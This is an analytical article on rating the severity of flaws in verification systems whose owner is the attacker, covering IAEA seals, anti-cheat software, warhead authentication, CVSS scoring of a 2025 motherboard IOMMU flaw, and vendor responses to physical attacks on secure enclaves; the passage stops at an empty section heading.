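# Rating the severity of flaws in verification systems when the inspected party is the attacker

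## What changes when the party being checked is the attacker?

A verification system is the equipment, software and procedures that let one party check whether another keeps to agreed rules. One of the simplest is a seal on a container. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, loop a wire through the lid of a container of nuclear material, close the wire with a small metal seal, and leave. The container stays in the inspected state's own store. When the inspectors return, they look for signs that someone has opened the container.

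The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal of this kind since the 1960s. Its cap and base have unique markings inside. An inspector checks the wire and the container on the spot, then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff examine it further. The agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021. It has since introduced an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that inspectors can check in the field and that will eventually replace the old one.

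A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show whether a container or instrument has been opened, not to prevent it. Iran removed IAEA seals in 2005, after notifying the agency, and removed more at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the agency's governors held an emergency meeting within days of the first removal and referred Iran to the UN Security Council soon after the second. The seals had done their job, since everyone knew they had been removed. A seal fails when the owner opens the container and closes it again without the inspector finding any sign of it.

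In this example, the IAEA is the verifier, the party that checks, and the state is the inspected party, which may own the equipment and gain from cheating. Technical papers often call the inspected party the prover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the two parties the "Prover", which may be a company or a government, and the "Verifier", terms it takes from computer security. A flaw is a weakness in a verification system that could let a violation pass, lead to a false accusation against an honest party, or leak that party's secrets.

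Severity is how bad people judge a flaw to be, while risk also counts how likely someone is to use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software and hardware flaws from 0 to 10, as a measure of severity and "not a measure of risk". The same make of seal hangs in stores around the world, and a way to reopen it undetected would be the same flaw in every store. How likely anyone is to use that flaw depends on what each government wants, so an inspectorate that rated risk would have the awkward task of estimating the intentions of the states it inspects.

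Both judgements rest on a threat model, a statement of which attackers and which kinds of access a system must withstand. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the usual one for people who design internet standards. It explains that a threat model identifies the threats that concern the designer and explicitly rules others out of scope, because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can break nearly any system. Its internet model assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network between two computers, but that neither computer has been compromised. It describes protecting a system when one of them has been compromised as "extraordinarily difficult". It also describes the purpose of systems security as keeping machines in the hands of authorised users, "for the purposes that the owners intend", but in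 the nuclear store the owner may intend the violation.

Rescorla and Korver discussed one problem that looks more like inspection, which is non-repudiation. This is the ability to show a third party that someone sent a message or signed a contract that they now want to disown. They called it very difficult to achieve in practice because one party wishes to prove something that the other wishes to deny, which is also true of every verification system.

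### Two jobs with one name

*International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) examines how this reversal affects everyday security work. Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that assessed the vulnerabilities of security devices, and Maerli was a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. They compared two activities called "safeguards". In domestic safeguards, a state protects and keeps account of its own nuclear material, against thieves, spies, saboteurs and disloyal employees. In international safeguards, the state becomes the potential adversary, and the IAEA gathers evidence on whether it is keeping its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

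The first change is that an international inspector, unlike a domestic defender, owns neither the building nor the material inside it. Johnston and Maerli could think of few other security applications in which the "good guys" openly install monitoring hardware on walls that belong to the "bad guys". A domestic defender uses video cameras to watch for intruders and double-check employees, and no adversary should ever get near them. An inspector's camera hangs on the adversary's wall, where the adversary has continuous and often unsupervised access to it. Johnston and Maerli considered protecting such cameras from tampering a largely unsolved problem, and they questioned the IAEA's habit of leaving its instruments and calibration standards unattended inside the facilities it inspects.

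Guards, technicians and fences that help a domestic defender can help an inspected state cheat. Johnston and Maerli dismissed a suggestion that the existing security fences at Russian nuclear sites could support treaty monitoring, because the Russians owned the fences and were the ones under inspection. Sometimes the host's staff must attach the seals, perhaps with inspectors watching, because the host may bar foreigners from handling its containers for fear of espionage. Workload can be another reason to rely on the host's staff. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) discusses a Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel where someone would have to apply, verify and remove seals about once a day for several decades, which would be an onerous burden for inspectors alone.

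The attacker's loyalties and risks also change. An employee who steals from the national store is probably betraying the country and risks injury, prison or death. An official who hides a violation from inspectors is often obeying the state and faces little physical or legal danger. The state itself may escape sanctions by bargaining, stalling or promising to behave better. Discovery is also slower. Domestic systems aim to respond within seconds or minutes, while evidence of a treaty violation may surface months later and then need long analysis before anyone acts.

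Johnston and Maerli estimated that a state can command "a million to a billion times more resources", counting people and money, than a domestic attacker, who is usually one person or a small group. They based this on group membership alone, so it illustrates scale and should not be treated as a measurement. They also allowed that an unusually powerful criminal group or a hostile foreign state might threaten a domestic store. It is harder to dispute that a state able to handle nuclear material already has scientists, and has or can hire experts in surreptitious entry, electronics, encryption and nuclear instruments. This matters for severity because many people rate a flaw as less severe when using it takes rare skill. A flaw that needs a laboratory and a year of work might reasonably rank low in a domestic store, but that lower rating is much harder to defend when the attacker runs national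 laboratories.

The last difference is secrecy. Domestic defenders classify the amounts of material at each site, the times of shipments and the details of their alarms and guards, so an attacker has to plan without this information. Inspectors cannot count on such secrecy, because the host may insist on understanding and approving any device that enters its facilities, and its reasons (safety, security, fear of spying) are legitimate. So the adversary may well have studied the device before the inspectors install it.

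Johnston and Maerli complained that, in practice, the people equipping inspectors had ignored all this. They said the IAEA had long adopted domestic technology, usually American, with little or no change. Their examples were the metal cup seal and the T-1 seal, both of which the United States developed for domestic use. Staff at the US national laboratories replied that the IAEA received modified versions, but Johnston's team examined those versions and found the changes very minor. The team's account of its own examination appears in an endnote without technical detail, and it does not establish that the seals were inadequate for inspections. The mistake could have happened because the experts whom the United States and other countries lent to the agency were mostly specialists in domestic safeguards. Johnston and Maerli expected some overlap in equipment, but they distrusted reuse without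 major modification or a careful analysis of the new job.

They also conceded that the adversary model has limits. Domestic security is openly hostile to its attackers, to the point that guards may have orders to shoot. International inspection depends on cooperation and some degree of mutual trust, and a party that behaves too much like an enemy tends to doom the agreement. In treaties between two countries, each side also inspects the other in turn. A host that withdraws its cooperation can defeat inspection without touching a seal, so the severity of an instrument's flaws matters only where inspectors can get in. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran was still keeping inspectors out of all the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. It had also not let them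 visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had declared the day before the bombing began. The IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

### The man at the end

Software researchers have studied the same situation and call the attacker the man at the end. Most computer security assumes that an outsider attacks machines operated by trustworthy people, as when a man in the middle intercepts the link between a bank and its customer. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) drops that assumption. Its attacker holds the device on which the protection runs, and can examine, probe and modify the device's hardware and software at will.

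The standard example is the smart electricity meter, which a utility installs to record how much electricity a household uses. Collberg points out in *Engineering Code Obfuscation* that a dishonest customer can tamper with the meter to avoid paying. A player can likewise alter the copy of an online game on a home computer to gain an advantage over others. The utility and the game company both rely on reports from a device held by someone who benefits if the reports are false, and the IAEA is in the same position with its seal.

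*Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) contrasts man-at-the-end attacks with ordinary software security, where an attacker starts with very little, such as unprivileged remote access to a web server, and has to gain further access. A man-at-the-end attacker starts with full control, so defenders can rely only on the protections inside their own software and whatever they keep on remote servers. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a remote man-at-the-end attack, in which a user gains an advantage over a trusted server by compromising the untrusted device that communicates with it. This is the closest match to inspection, because the verifier keeps something out of the owner's reach. When inspectors take a cut seal back to Vienna, the examination there serves the same role as the server.

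Researchers in this field expect their defences to fail eventually. Collberg assumes that the attacker will in time compromise every asset in the device, so a defence can at best delay the attack. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, likewise considers complete prevention impossible with present practical methods, and describes the goal as making the attack cost more than it returns. On this view, severity depends less on whether an attack works than on how long it takes, what it costs and how widely others can repeat it. These economic measures probably matter less when the attacker is a state. A seller of game cheats stops when the business loses money, but a government hiding a weapons programme may not judge by profit, and Johnston and Maerli's comparison of resources suggests that it could bear great expense.

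Attackers also differ in how much control they have over the device. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied cheating in 11 popular shooting games and found that the usual threat model overstates what the ordinary cheater can do. Customers of cheat sellers run an unaltered copy of Windows, and the game company's protection may run with deeper operating system privileges than the cheat has. In principle that favours the defender, yet the study found cheats on sale for every game. If a threat model specifies only that the owner is the attacker, two assessors could make different assumptions about how much the owner can do.

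None of this work has produced an agreed measure. De Sutter and Schrittwieser (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation, the practice of making a program hard to understand, and concluded that there is no universally accepted method for measuring the strength of such protections. This is partly because an attacker who controls everything can reach the same goal in many ways. The effort an attack takes can also change. As De Sutter notes, once someone publishes a tool for undoing a protection, everybody can use it, and an attack that took an expert months may take the next person very little time.

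### Three ways to fail

So far the failure in view has been the missed violation. A verification system can also accuse an honest party, and it can expose the inspected party's secrets. Physicists who design checks on nuclear warheads have to deal with all three at once. Under a future disarmament treaty, a state (the host) would present warheads for dismantling, and inspectors would need to confirm that the objects were genuine without learning how they were built. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) sets out three requirements for such a procedure:

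- completeness, meaning that it accepts authentic warheads;
- soundness, meaning that it rejects hoaxes;
- privacy, meaning that it reveals no secret information.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) applies nearly the same list and states the last item strictly. The inspector should learn nothing from an honest host except whether the object is genuine.

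Which side a flaw harms depends on the property that fails. If soundness fails, the host can cheat the inspecting side by dismantling dummies and keeping its real warheads in a secret reserve. If completeness fails, the procedure raises a false alarm, and an honest host is accused of a violation it did not commit. A privacy failure also hurts the host, but the inspecting side may gain from it, since design details could help a rival adjust its countermeasures. The inspecting side therefore has a motive to exploit this kind of flaw. Leakage is a serious problem, as well as cheating. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, concern about leakage has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

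Fixing one flaw can also worsen another. Giving inspectors a more detailed measurement makes it harder to pass off a hoax, but it also makes secrets more likely to leak. The damage from a leak depends partly on the inspector. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring how much an inspector learns, given what the inspector already knew and which design details the host most needs to protect.

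A single severity score doesn't show which party a flaw harms. Suppose a warhead detector has two flaws, and an assessor gives both the same high score. One lets a well-made dummy pass as a real weapon, and the other lets an inspector work out the composition of the real weapon. The inspecting state would want the first flaw fixed before it trusted another reading. The host might accept the first flaw, but would refuse to let the detector into the building until someone had fixed the second.

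## How does CVSS score an attack by a machine's own owner?

A CVSS score combines an analyst's ratings of a flaw on a fixed list of metrics, such as how close an attacker must get and what damage can follow. Analysts publish these ratings beside the score as a line of abbreviations, called the vector, so that others can check how they reached the number. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit, owns CVSS. It released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023, but some manufacturers still publish scores under version 3.1.

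FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification (2023) sorts the metrics into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw and stay the same over time and across users. Threat metrics record whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published the means to do so. Environmental metrics let an organisation that uses the product adjust the score to its own circumstances. Supplemental metrics add context, such as how much work a fix takes, and never change the score. A base score of 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

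The base group has eleven metrics. Five describe how the attack works and six describe the damage.

| Base metric | What the analyst records | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network; adjacent (for example, the same local network or Bluetooth range); local (through the machine's own keyboard, a login session or a file that someone opens); physical (touching the machine) |
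| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get round built-in defences or obtain a secret specific to the target | Low; high |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions that are not there for security, such as the exact timing of two operations | None; present |
| Privileges required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None; low; high (such as an administrator's) |
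| User interaction | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None; passive; active |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (three metrics) | Secrets exposed, data altered or service lost in the system that contains the flaw | High; low; none |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (three metrics) | The same kinds of damage in other systems that the attack affects | High; low; none |

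Analysts using CVSS must assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and knows the system's usual defences well. This assumption fits inspection, where the host may have studied a device before it enters the building, but several of CVSS's other assumptions fit much less well.

### Why remote attacks score higher

FIRST counts attack vector towards severity because more people could attack a flaw across a network than one that requires touching the device, which it thinks warrants a higher score. This makes sense for a company protecting its own servers, since a locked door keeps out nearly everybody who might want to attack them.

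CVSS's attack vector metric scores remote attacks higher than physical ones on the grounds that more people could carry them out. This reasoning fails in a nuclear store, where the party with a reason to hide the opening of a container is the state that owns the store, which already has physical access. The violation that inspectors missed would be no larger if a billion other people could also reach the seal. An online game has many potential cheaters, but requiring physical access excludes none of them, because each can touch their own machine. If an attack needs special hardware, the price may still deter players, but attack vector doesn't measure price.

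The argument also fits poorly with FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), which describes the base score as independent of any factor associated with threat or with where the system runs. A count of potential attackers looks much more like an estimate of likelihood. The route of an attack is a fixed property of the flaw, as FIRST could reply, but the weight that analysts must give to the route rests on a guess about who is likely to use it.

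Version 4.0 builds this ranking into its structure. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out how attack vector, privileges and user interaction combine into three levels. Every physical attack falls into the lowest level, even if it needs no privileges and nobody else's help. A local attack that needs full administrator rights but nobody else's help falls into the middle level. This order makes some sense for an outsider, who may find it easier to steal an administrator's password than to enter the building, but an owner already has the password and access to the building.

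These rankings come from expert opinion. FIRST's volunteers grouped the roughly 15 million possible combinations of base, threat and environmental metrics into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets with one another, and the volunteers turned the comparisons into a ranking using Elo, the method that rates chess players from their results. Five of the working group's more than thirty members then marked where the boundary between medium and high should fall, and FIRST averaged their answers. The result is a reasonable record of how security specialists rank flaws in general, but FIRST did not ask them to rank flaws for someone who distrusts the machine's owner.

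### Rights the owner already has

CVSS gives an attack a lower score the more privileges it requires, because an outsider must first obtain them. In version 3.1, a local attack that does the greatest possible damage within one system scores 8.4 if it needs no privileges and 6.7 if it needs an administrator's. The owner of a home computer usually has those privileges already, so the lower score is misleading.

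FIRST's specification adds that accounts which attackers can set up for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement, and an analyst might treat an owner's administrator account the same way. The metric is also still partly useful when the attacker owns the machine. Collins and colleagues found that a game company's protection may run with deeper privileges than a cheat, so a flaw that needs those privileges is harder for a player to use. But the scale stops at "high", for which the specification's example is administrative control, so it can't separate an ordinary administrator from someone who can alter the code beneath the operating system.

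The User Interaction metric has almost no purpose when the attacker owns the machine. It lowers the score when an attack needs cooperation from someone other than the attacker. FIRST's examples of active cooperation include dismissing a security warning and connecting a device. An outsider has to trick someone into doing these things, but cheating owners can do them themselves.

The attack complexity metric applies better to owners, since they must usually get round the same defences as outsiders. However, FIRST excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes, which software-protection researchers treat as central and some certification schemes count in a points score called attack potential. The attack requirements metric is less clearly suited to owners. FIRST's examples include a race condition, where the attack works only if two operations happen in the right order, and a position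 on the network path between two computers. Outsiders may have little control over either, but an owner can restart the machine and try again repeatedly, and often runs the network too.

### Damage to whom?

The damage metrics are harder to apply when the attacker owns the machine. FIRST tells analysts to count only an increase in access, a gain in privileges or some "other negative outcome" of the attack. On an ordinary view, a player who reads the memory of their own computer has gained access to something they already owned. An attack harms integrity if it makes an "unauthorized modification" of data, but the analyst has to decide whose authorization counts, and no metric records that decision. A player who alters the game's data in memory has done no damage if the owner's authorization counts, but the damage may be total if the game company's does.

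Two passages in the User Guide support the verifier's side. One concerns secure enclaves, which are areas of a processor that hold code and data apart from the rest of the machine. The guide tells analysts to respect the boundary between an enclave and everything else, including the operating system's core. If a flaw lets other software read or alter the enclave's contents, that counts as damage. Under CVSS, a computer can therefore have a part that even its own operating system has no right to enter.

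The other passage describes a system with several administrators, one of whom lets an outsider in. The system keeps no log, so nobody can tell which administrator did it. The guilty administrator never exceeded their own rights, but FIRST scores the missing log as damage to integrity because the administrator can deny the act. This is the non-repudiation problem that Rescorla and Korver found difficult, and it is the closest the guide comes to an inspection. Here the organisation that owns the system is deceived, whereas in a nuclear inspection it would be the one denying the act.

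An analyst might instead place the damage in a subsequent system, such as the game company's server. The User Guide supports this when a flaw in a component that provides protection or authentication affects systems in a different security domain. But if a web server crashes, the guide treats its users' loss as secondary and doesn't count it as damage to a subsequent system. When a cheat goes unnoticed, the game server keeps working normally and the honest players lose. An analyst could still argue that the server has lost integrity because it now holds false information, since FIRST defines integrity in terms of trustworthiness and veracity. Another could reasonably disagree, and the two would publish different vectors for the same flaw.

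### The motherboard flaw

In 2025, Riot Games, which makes the shooting game *Valorant*, found a flaw involving a way for plug-in hardware to reach a computer's memory. The flaw is a real test case for how CVSS scores an attack by a machine's own owner.

A computer's memory holds most of what it is working on, and programs reach it through the processor, under the operating system's control. Some plug-in hardware can bypass the processor and read and write memory directly, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Cheaters can buy DMA cards that reach a running game's memory without passing through Windows, where anti-cheat software monitors activity. Riot Games says cheats that use these devices have been the most effective kind for years, and the most expensive.

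The defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that checks each device's requests and blocks any the device has no permission to make. Firmware, the code built into the motherboard that runs before the operating system, has to switch the unit on.

On some motherboards, the firmware reported that this protection was active even though it had failed to start the unit properly. A plugged-in device could therefore read or change memory for a short time after the computer started, before the operating system's defences had loaded. A cheat could use that time to insert its own code and hide it before Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat software, began to run. Vanguard then could not reliably determine whether the machine had been tampered with, because it relied on the firmware's false report.

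According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), manufacturers first received notice of the flaw in August 2025. The note made the flaw public on 17 December and credits Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot with discovering it. It lists affected products from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI, with a separate number for each manufacturer in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Gigabyte's is CVE-2025-14302.

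CERT/CC's note is written for owners who want protection. It describes a "physically present attacker" who might read sensitive data or tamper with the start-up process, and it urges prompt updates wherever physical access is hard to control. In its statement for the same note, ASUS advises customers to avoid unknown add-on devices that lack security certification. That advice is good for an office, but it does not stop a cheater, who has bought the device on purpose. The cheater also decides whether to fix the flaw, because it remains until the computer's owner installs new firmware. Riot therefore required certain players whose machines or accounts had raised suspicion to install the update before playing *Valorant*.

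### From 6.8 to 9.8

Gigabyte rated its version of the flaw 6.8, or medium, under CVSS 3.1. Its published vector describes an attack that requires physical access (AV:P) but has low complexity (AC:L) and needs no privileges (PR:N) or user interaction (UI:N). Scope is unchanged (S:U), meaning the damage stays within the part of the system under one security authority. The impact on confidentiality (C:H), integrity (I:H) and availability (A:H) is high.

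FIRST's specification for version 3.1 assigns a constant to each answer. High damage is worth 0.56. A physical attack vector is worth 0.2, low complexity 0.77, and the absence of any need for privileges or for another user 0.85 each. With unchanged scope, the calculation runs as follows:

- Combined damage = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.915
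- Base score = 5.873 + 0.915 = 6.788, which the rules round up to 6.8

Now suppose that an attacker could do exactly the same thing across a network. The constant for attack vector rises from 0.2 to 0.85 and everything else stays as it was:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

That would be rated critical. The entire three-point difference between the two scores comes from the need for physical access, which is no barrier to someone cheating on their own computer. Gigabyte gave every other metric except scope its most severe value. With scope set to changed, the score would be 7.6, the maximum for a physical attack in version 3.1. The critical band starts at 9.0, so a flaw that requires physical access can never be rated critical.

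Under version 4.0, the published score for the same flaw is 7.0, or high. This is only slightly above the version 3.1 score, but 7.0 is a common cut-off. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* uses fixing every flaw that scores 7.0 or more as an example of a severity-based policy. An organisation with that policy would fix this flaw under version 4.0 but not under version 3.1.

Riot called the flaw "critical", but did not base the word on a CVSS score. It wrote that the flaw would have "completely nullified" every existing technology for detecting or preventing DMA cheats, including those of other game companies, if nobody had noticed it. Riot was describing its own discovery in an announcement to players, and it didn't say how many cheaters had used the flaw. Still, its reasoning is easy to follow, because the flaw left anti-cheat software relying on a false report about the machine, and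 a better detector that started later would have had the same problem.

For an honest owner, the attacker would be a thief or a malicious visitor, who would need to reach the computer, plug in a suitable device and be there when it starts. Medium seems a fair rating for that risk. For Riot, the attacker is the owner, who already has physical access to the computer.

### How far can users adjust the score?

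Defenders of CVSS can say that Riot and Gigabyte were measuring different things. FIRST warns against using base scores alone to assess risk, and lists regulatory requirements, financial losses and damage to reputation among the matters outside the scheme. It expects organisations that use a product to add threat and environmental metrics. On this view, the 6.8 was a starting point, and treating it as Riot's final score was a misuse.

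The threat group in version 4.0 has one metric, exploit maturity. Its most severe value, "attacked", applies if someone has reported an attack or if tools that make one easier are available, even privately. That suits games, where people sell cheats. The default is equally severe, so the metric can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. It lowers the score most when analysts know of no attacks, tools or published demonstrations. A state that successfully hid a violation from inspectors would leave the same record. FIRST's rules offer some protection because an analyst without reliable information can keep the default, but the analyst has to recognise that a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none happened.

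Environmental metrics let an organisation replace any base metric value with one that fits its own circumstances, and FIRST explicitly allows changes that raise the score. In one of its examples, a function normally requires high privileges, but everyone in the organisation receives administrator rights by default, so the analyst may change the privileges required to "none". By the same reasoning, a game company could disregard privileges that every player has on their own machine. It could also change user interaction to "none", since the player needs no persuading. For many flaws, these two changes would remove much of the error in the score.

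They don't change the motherboard flaw's score, because both answers are already "none". The attack vector keeps the score low, but the analyst must choose from the same four values, and no other value would be accurate because the attacker does touch the machine. Entering "network" would give a score of 9.8, but the published vector would then misdescribe the attack. FIRST provides no way to record the true route without the assumption about how many people can use it.

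Organisations can also state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to them. Under version 3.1, a high requirement multiplies the damage by 1.5, but the formula caps combined damage at 0.915. The motherboard flaw's combined damage is already 0.9148, so even the strongest requirements leave its score at 6.8. Version 4.0 sets requirements to high by default, so an organisation can only lower them. If an analyst could justify changing the scope under version 3.1, the score would rise but remain below critical.

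It is also not entirely clear whose environment counts. FIRST assigns these metrics to the "consumer", an organisation judging the effect on its own computing environment. The motherboard's consumer is the player. Riot neither owns nor runs the player's computer, but it depends on that computer, and FIRST's definitions include harm to an organisation's customers, which would cover honest players. Riot could therefore reasonably claim to be a consumer too. Even so, its adjusted score would apply only to Riot, and others would still see the base score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes base assessments and leaves the threat and environmental metrics to its users.

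Version 4.0 covers one harm beyond computers. If a flaw could predictably injure someone, an organisation can record this under "safety", which may raise the score. The standard has no similar entry for a treaty violation that inspectors miss or a false report that a verifier accepts. FIRST lets outsiders add groups of metrics that can alter the score, provided they leave the existing definitions and formulas unchanged. It mentions privacy, safety, cars and healthcare as fields that might add them. A verifier could also write its own metrics, but FIRST's working group would only advise on them, not officially approve them.

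### Two alternatives to a severity score

Organisations that find CVSS too blunt often turn to one of two other schemes. One is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the number with a decision about what to do. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), an analyst bases this decision on factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attack would give, how exposed the system is, and what the effect would be on safety or on the organisation's work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has built SSVC into its own method.

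SSVC suits a verifier better in one respect, because it takes into account the consequences for a particular organisation's work. A game company could record that the flaw undermines fair play, and an inspectorate that it undermines inspection. Its weak point is how it rates exposure. CERT/CC's *System Exposure* rates a local program, or one on a highly controlled network, as having "small" exposure, which is right if the attacker is outside trying to get in. But a camera in a sealed room with no network connection would get the same rating even if the room belonged to the inspected state.

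The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the wild within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model uses inputs including the flaw's age, the product's maker, online mentions, published attack code and the CVSS metrics. It does not account for the damage an attack would do or the defences in a particular place. Empirical Security, which builds the model, announced a fifth version for June 2026 that scores all of the more than 318,000 published CVE entries.

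EPSS is useful to a defender with thousands of flaws to fix and many unknown attackers, because past attacks are a fair guide to what such attackers will do next. But a verifier is usually concerned with a particular inspected party. Past attacks on office software are little help in predicting whether one government will tamper with one camera, and if that government succeeds, its attack will never enter the data. Equipment built specially for inspections may not appear in the CVE catalogue, in which case EPSS gives it no score.

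## What happens when a vendor says the owner's attacks are out of scope?

Flaws in widely sold products can also go without a score. Before anyone rates a flaw, someone, usually the product's maker, has to accept that it is one. If an attack falls outside the threat model the company chose, the company can reply that the product works as designed, and nobody rates the severity. Companies often leave attacks by the machine's owner out of their threat models.

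This matters a great deal for processors meant to keep secrets from whoever runs them. These processors use secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are closed even to the machine's operating system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected parts of a program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer might rent on a cloud company's server. The TEE also hides the customer's data from the hypervisor, the program the cloud company uses to manage these virtual machines.

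A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software a device is running. A customer can check the signature before sending anything confidential. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel, and from the customer who controls the data. The customer corresponds to a verifier and the cloud company to an inspected party, while the chipmaker vouches for the machine to both.

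Descriptions of these products treat the machine's operator as a possible attacker. Ozga, Valdez and colleagues (2023) wrote that TDX is for a threat model in which the host platform is "untrustworthy or adversarial". Bertani, in *Confidential Computing*, reported that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, wants to make attacks on protected data "not economically or logically viable" for a platform's owner or operator, as well as for an intruder.

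### The attacks of autumn 2025

Between late September and late October 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each let someone with physical access to a server defeat the memory protection of Intel or AMD processors and, in some cases, obtain the keys that sign attestations. Anyone holding such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the customer's check that it is protected. The first two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also worked on recent servers, including those with Intel's Xeon 6 processors.

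Intel responded to WireTap by saying that its memory encryption gave only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and did not stop them from altering data or putting old data back (The Hacker News, 2025). It therefore considered such attacks out of scope and did "not plan to issue a CVE". After the TEE.fail attack appeared, Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change this position.

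AMD gave much the same answer. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published on 30 September, announced no fixes because the attack was outside AMD's published threat model for SEV-SNP. Four weeks later, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeated this for TEE.fail. Neither company's notices give a CVE number or a severity score for these attacks.

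AMD had treated a related report differently a year earlier. A list of security notices from the server maker MiTAC Computing includes a December 2024 report that an attacker might undermine SEV-SNP by misleading a server about its memory. That flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2024-21944, and the list includes firmware versions that fix it. AMD didn't explain the difference in its 2025 notice. It may have been partly because a firmware fix was available for the earlier flaw, although the CVE Program's rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists.

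### What changed in 2026

Neither company's 2026 publications bring physical attacks into scope, but they give verifiers more information. Intel (2026) revised a technical paper, first released in November 2025, that sets out what its memory protection covers. Intel marks every protection against software attacks "yes", but claims only "partial" protection of confidentiality against physical attacks, with footnotes that narrow it further. Protection against physical alteration is partial in one mode and absent in the other, and neither mode stops an attacker from putting old data back. The paper first appeared a month after TEE.fail, so earlier buyers could not have consulted it.

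In April 2026, Intel responded to a researcher who reported extracting an SGX key from an older, low-cost processor. It said that the researcher had physical access and had used machines without current fixes, but that its attestation service would refer to an updated security advisory for the affected processors. A verifier that consults the service could then learn of the problem without relying on the machine's owner.

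AMD went further in one case and fixed a flaw even though it placed the attack outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August 2026, described an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the AMD Security Processor, part of the hardware on which SEV-SNP depends. AMD had begun releasing the fixes in November 2025 as an additional layer of defence. The notice gives no CVE number or score, so the flaw has no public severity rating.

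Vendors usually respond differently when the owner attacks through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that lets a hypervisor interfere with a customer's virtual machine. AMD gave the flaw a CVE number and released fixes. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported two more attacks of this kind. One, Mior, can fake the signed report that states which software a virtual machine is running. AMD planned to give server makers firmware against Mior in December.

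Mior and TEE.fail can both leave a verifier with a false attestation, and in both the attacker may be the server's operator. AMD is fixing Mior but has declined to fix TEE.fail because of how the attacker carries it out.

Some software attacks are out of scope as well. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a host that observes how a protected virtual machine uses memory and may be able to work out secrets from the patterns. AMD called these techniques known, documented and out of scope, and advised programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. It gave the same answer in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*.

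| Report | Route | AMD's response | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest stack pointer corruption | Software, through the hypervisor | Fixed | Yes |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Out of scope, not fixed | None in AMD's notice |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Out of scope, not fixed | None in AMD's notice |
| Code execution on the security processor | Physical | Out of scope, but fixed | None in AMD's notice |
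| TDXRay | Software, by observing memory use | Out of scope, with advice for programmers | AMD saw no new vulnerability |

### Who controls the server room?

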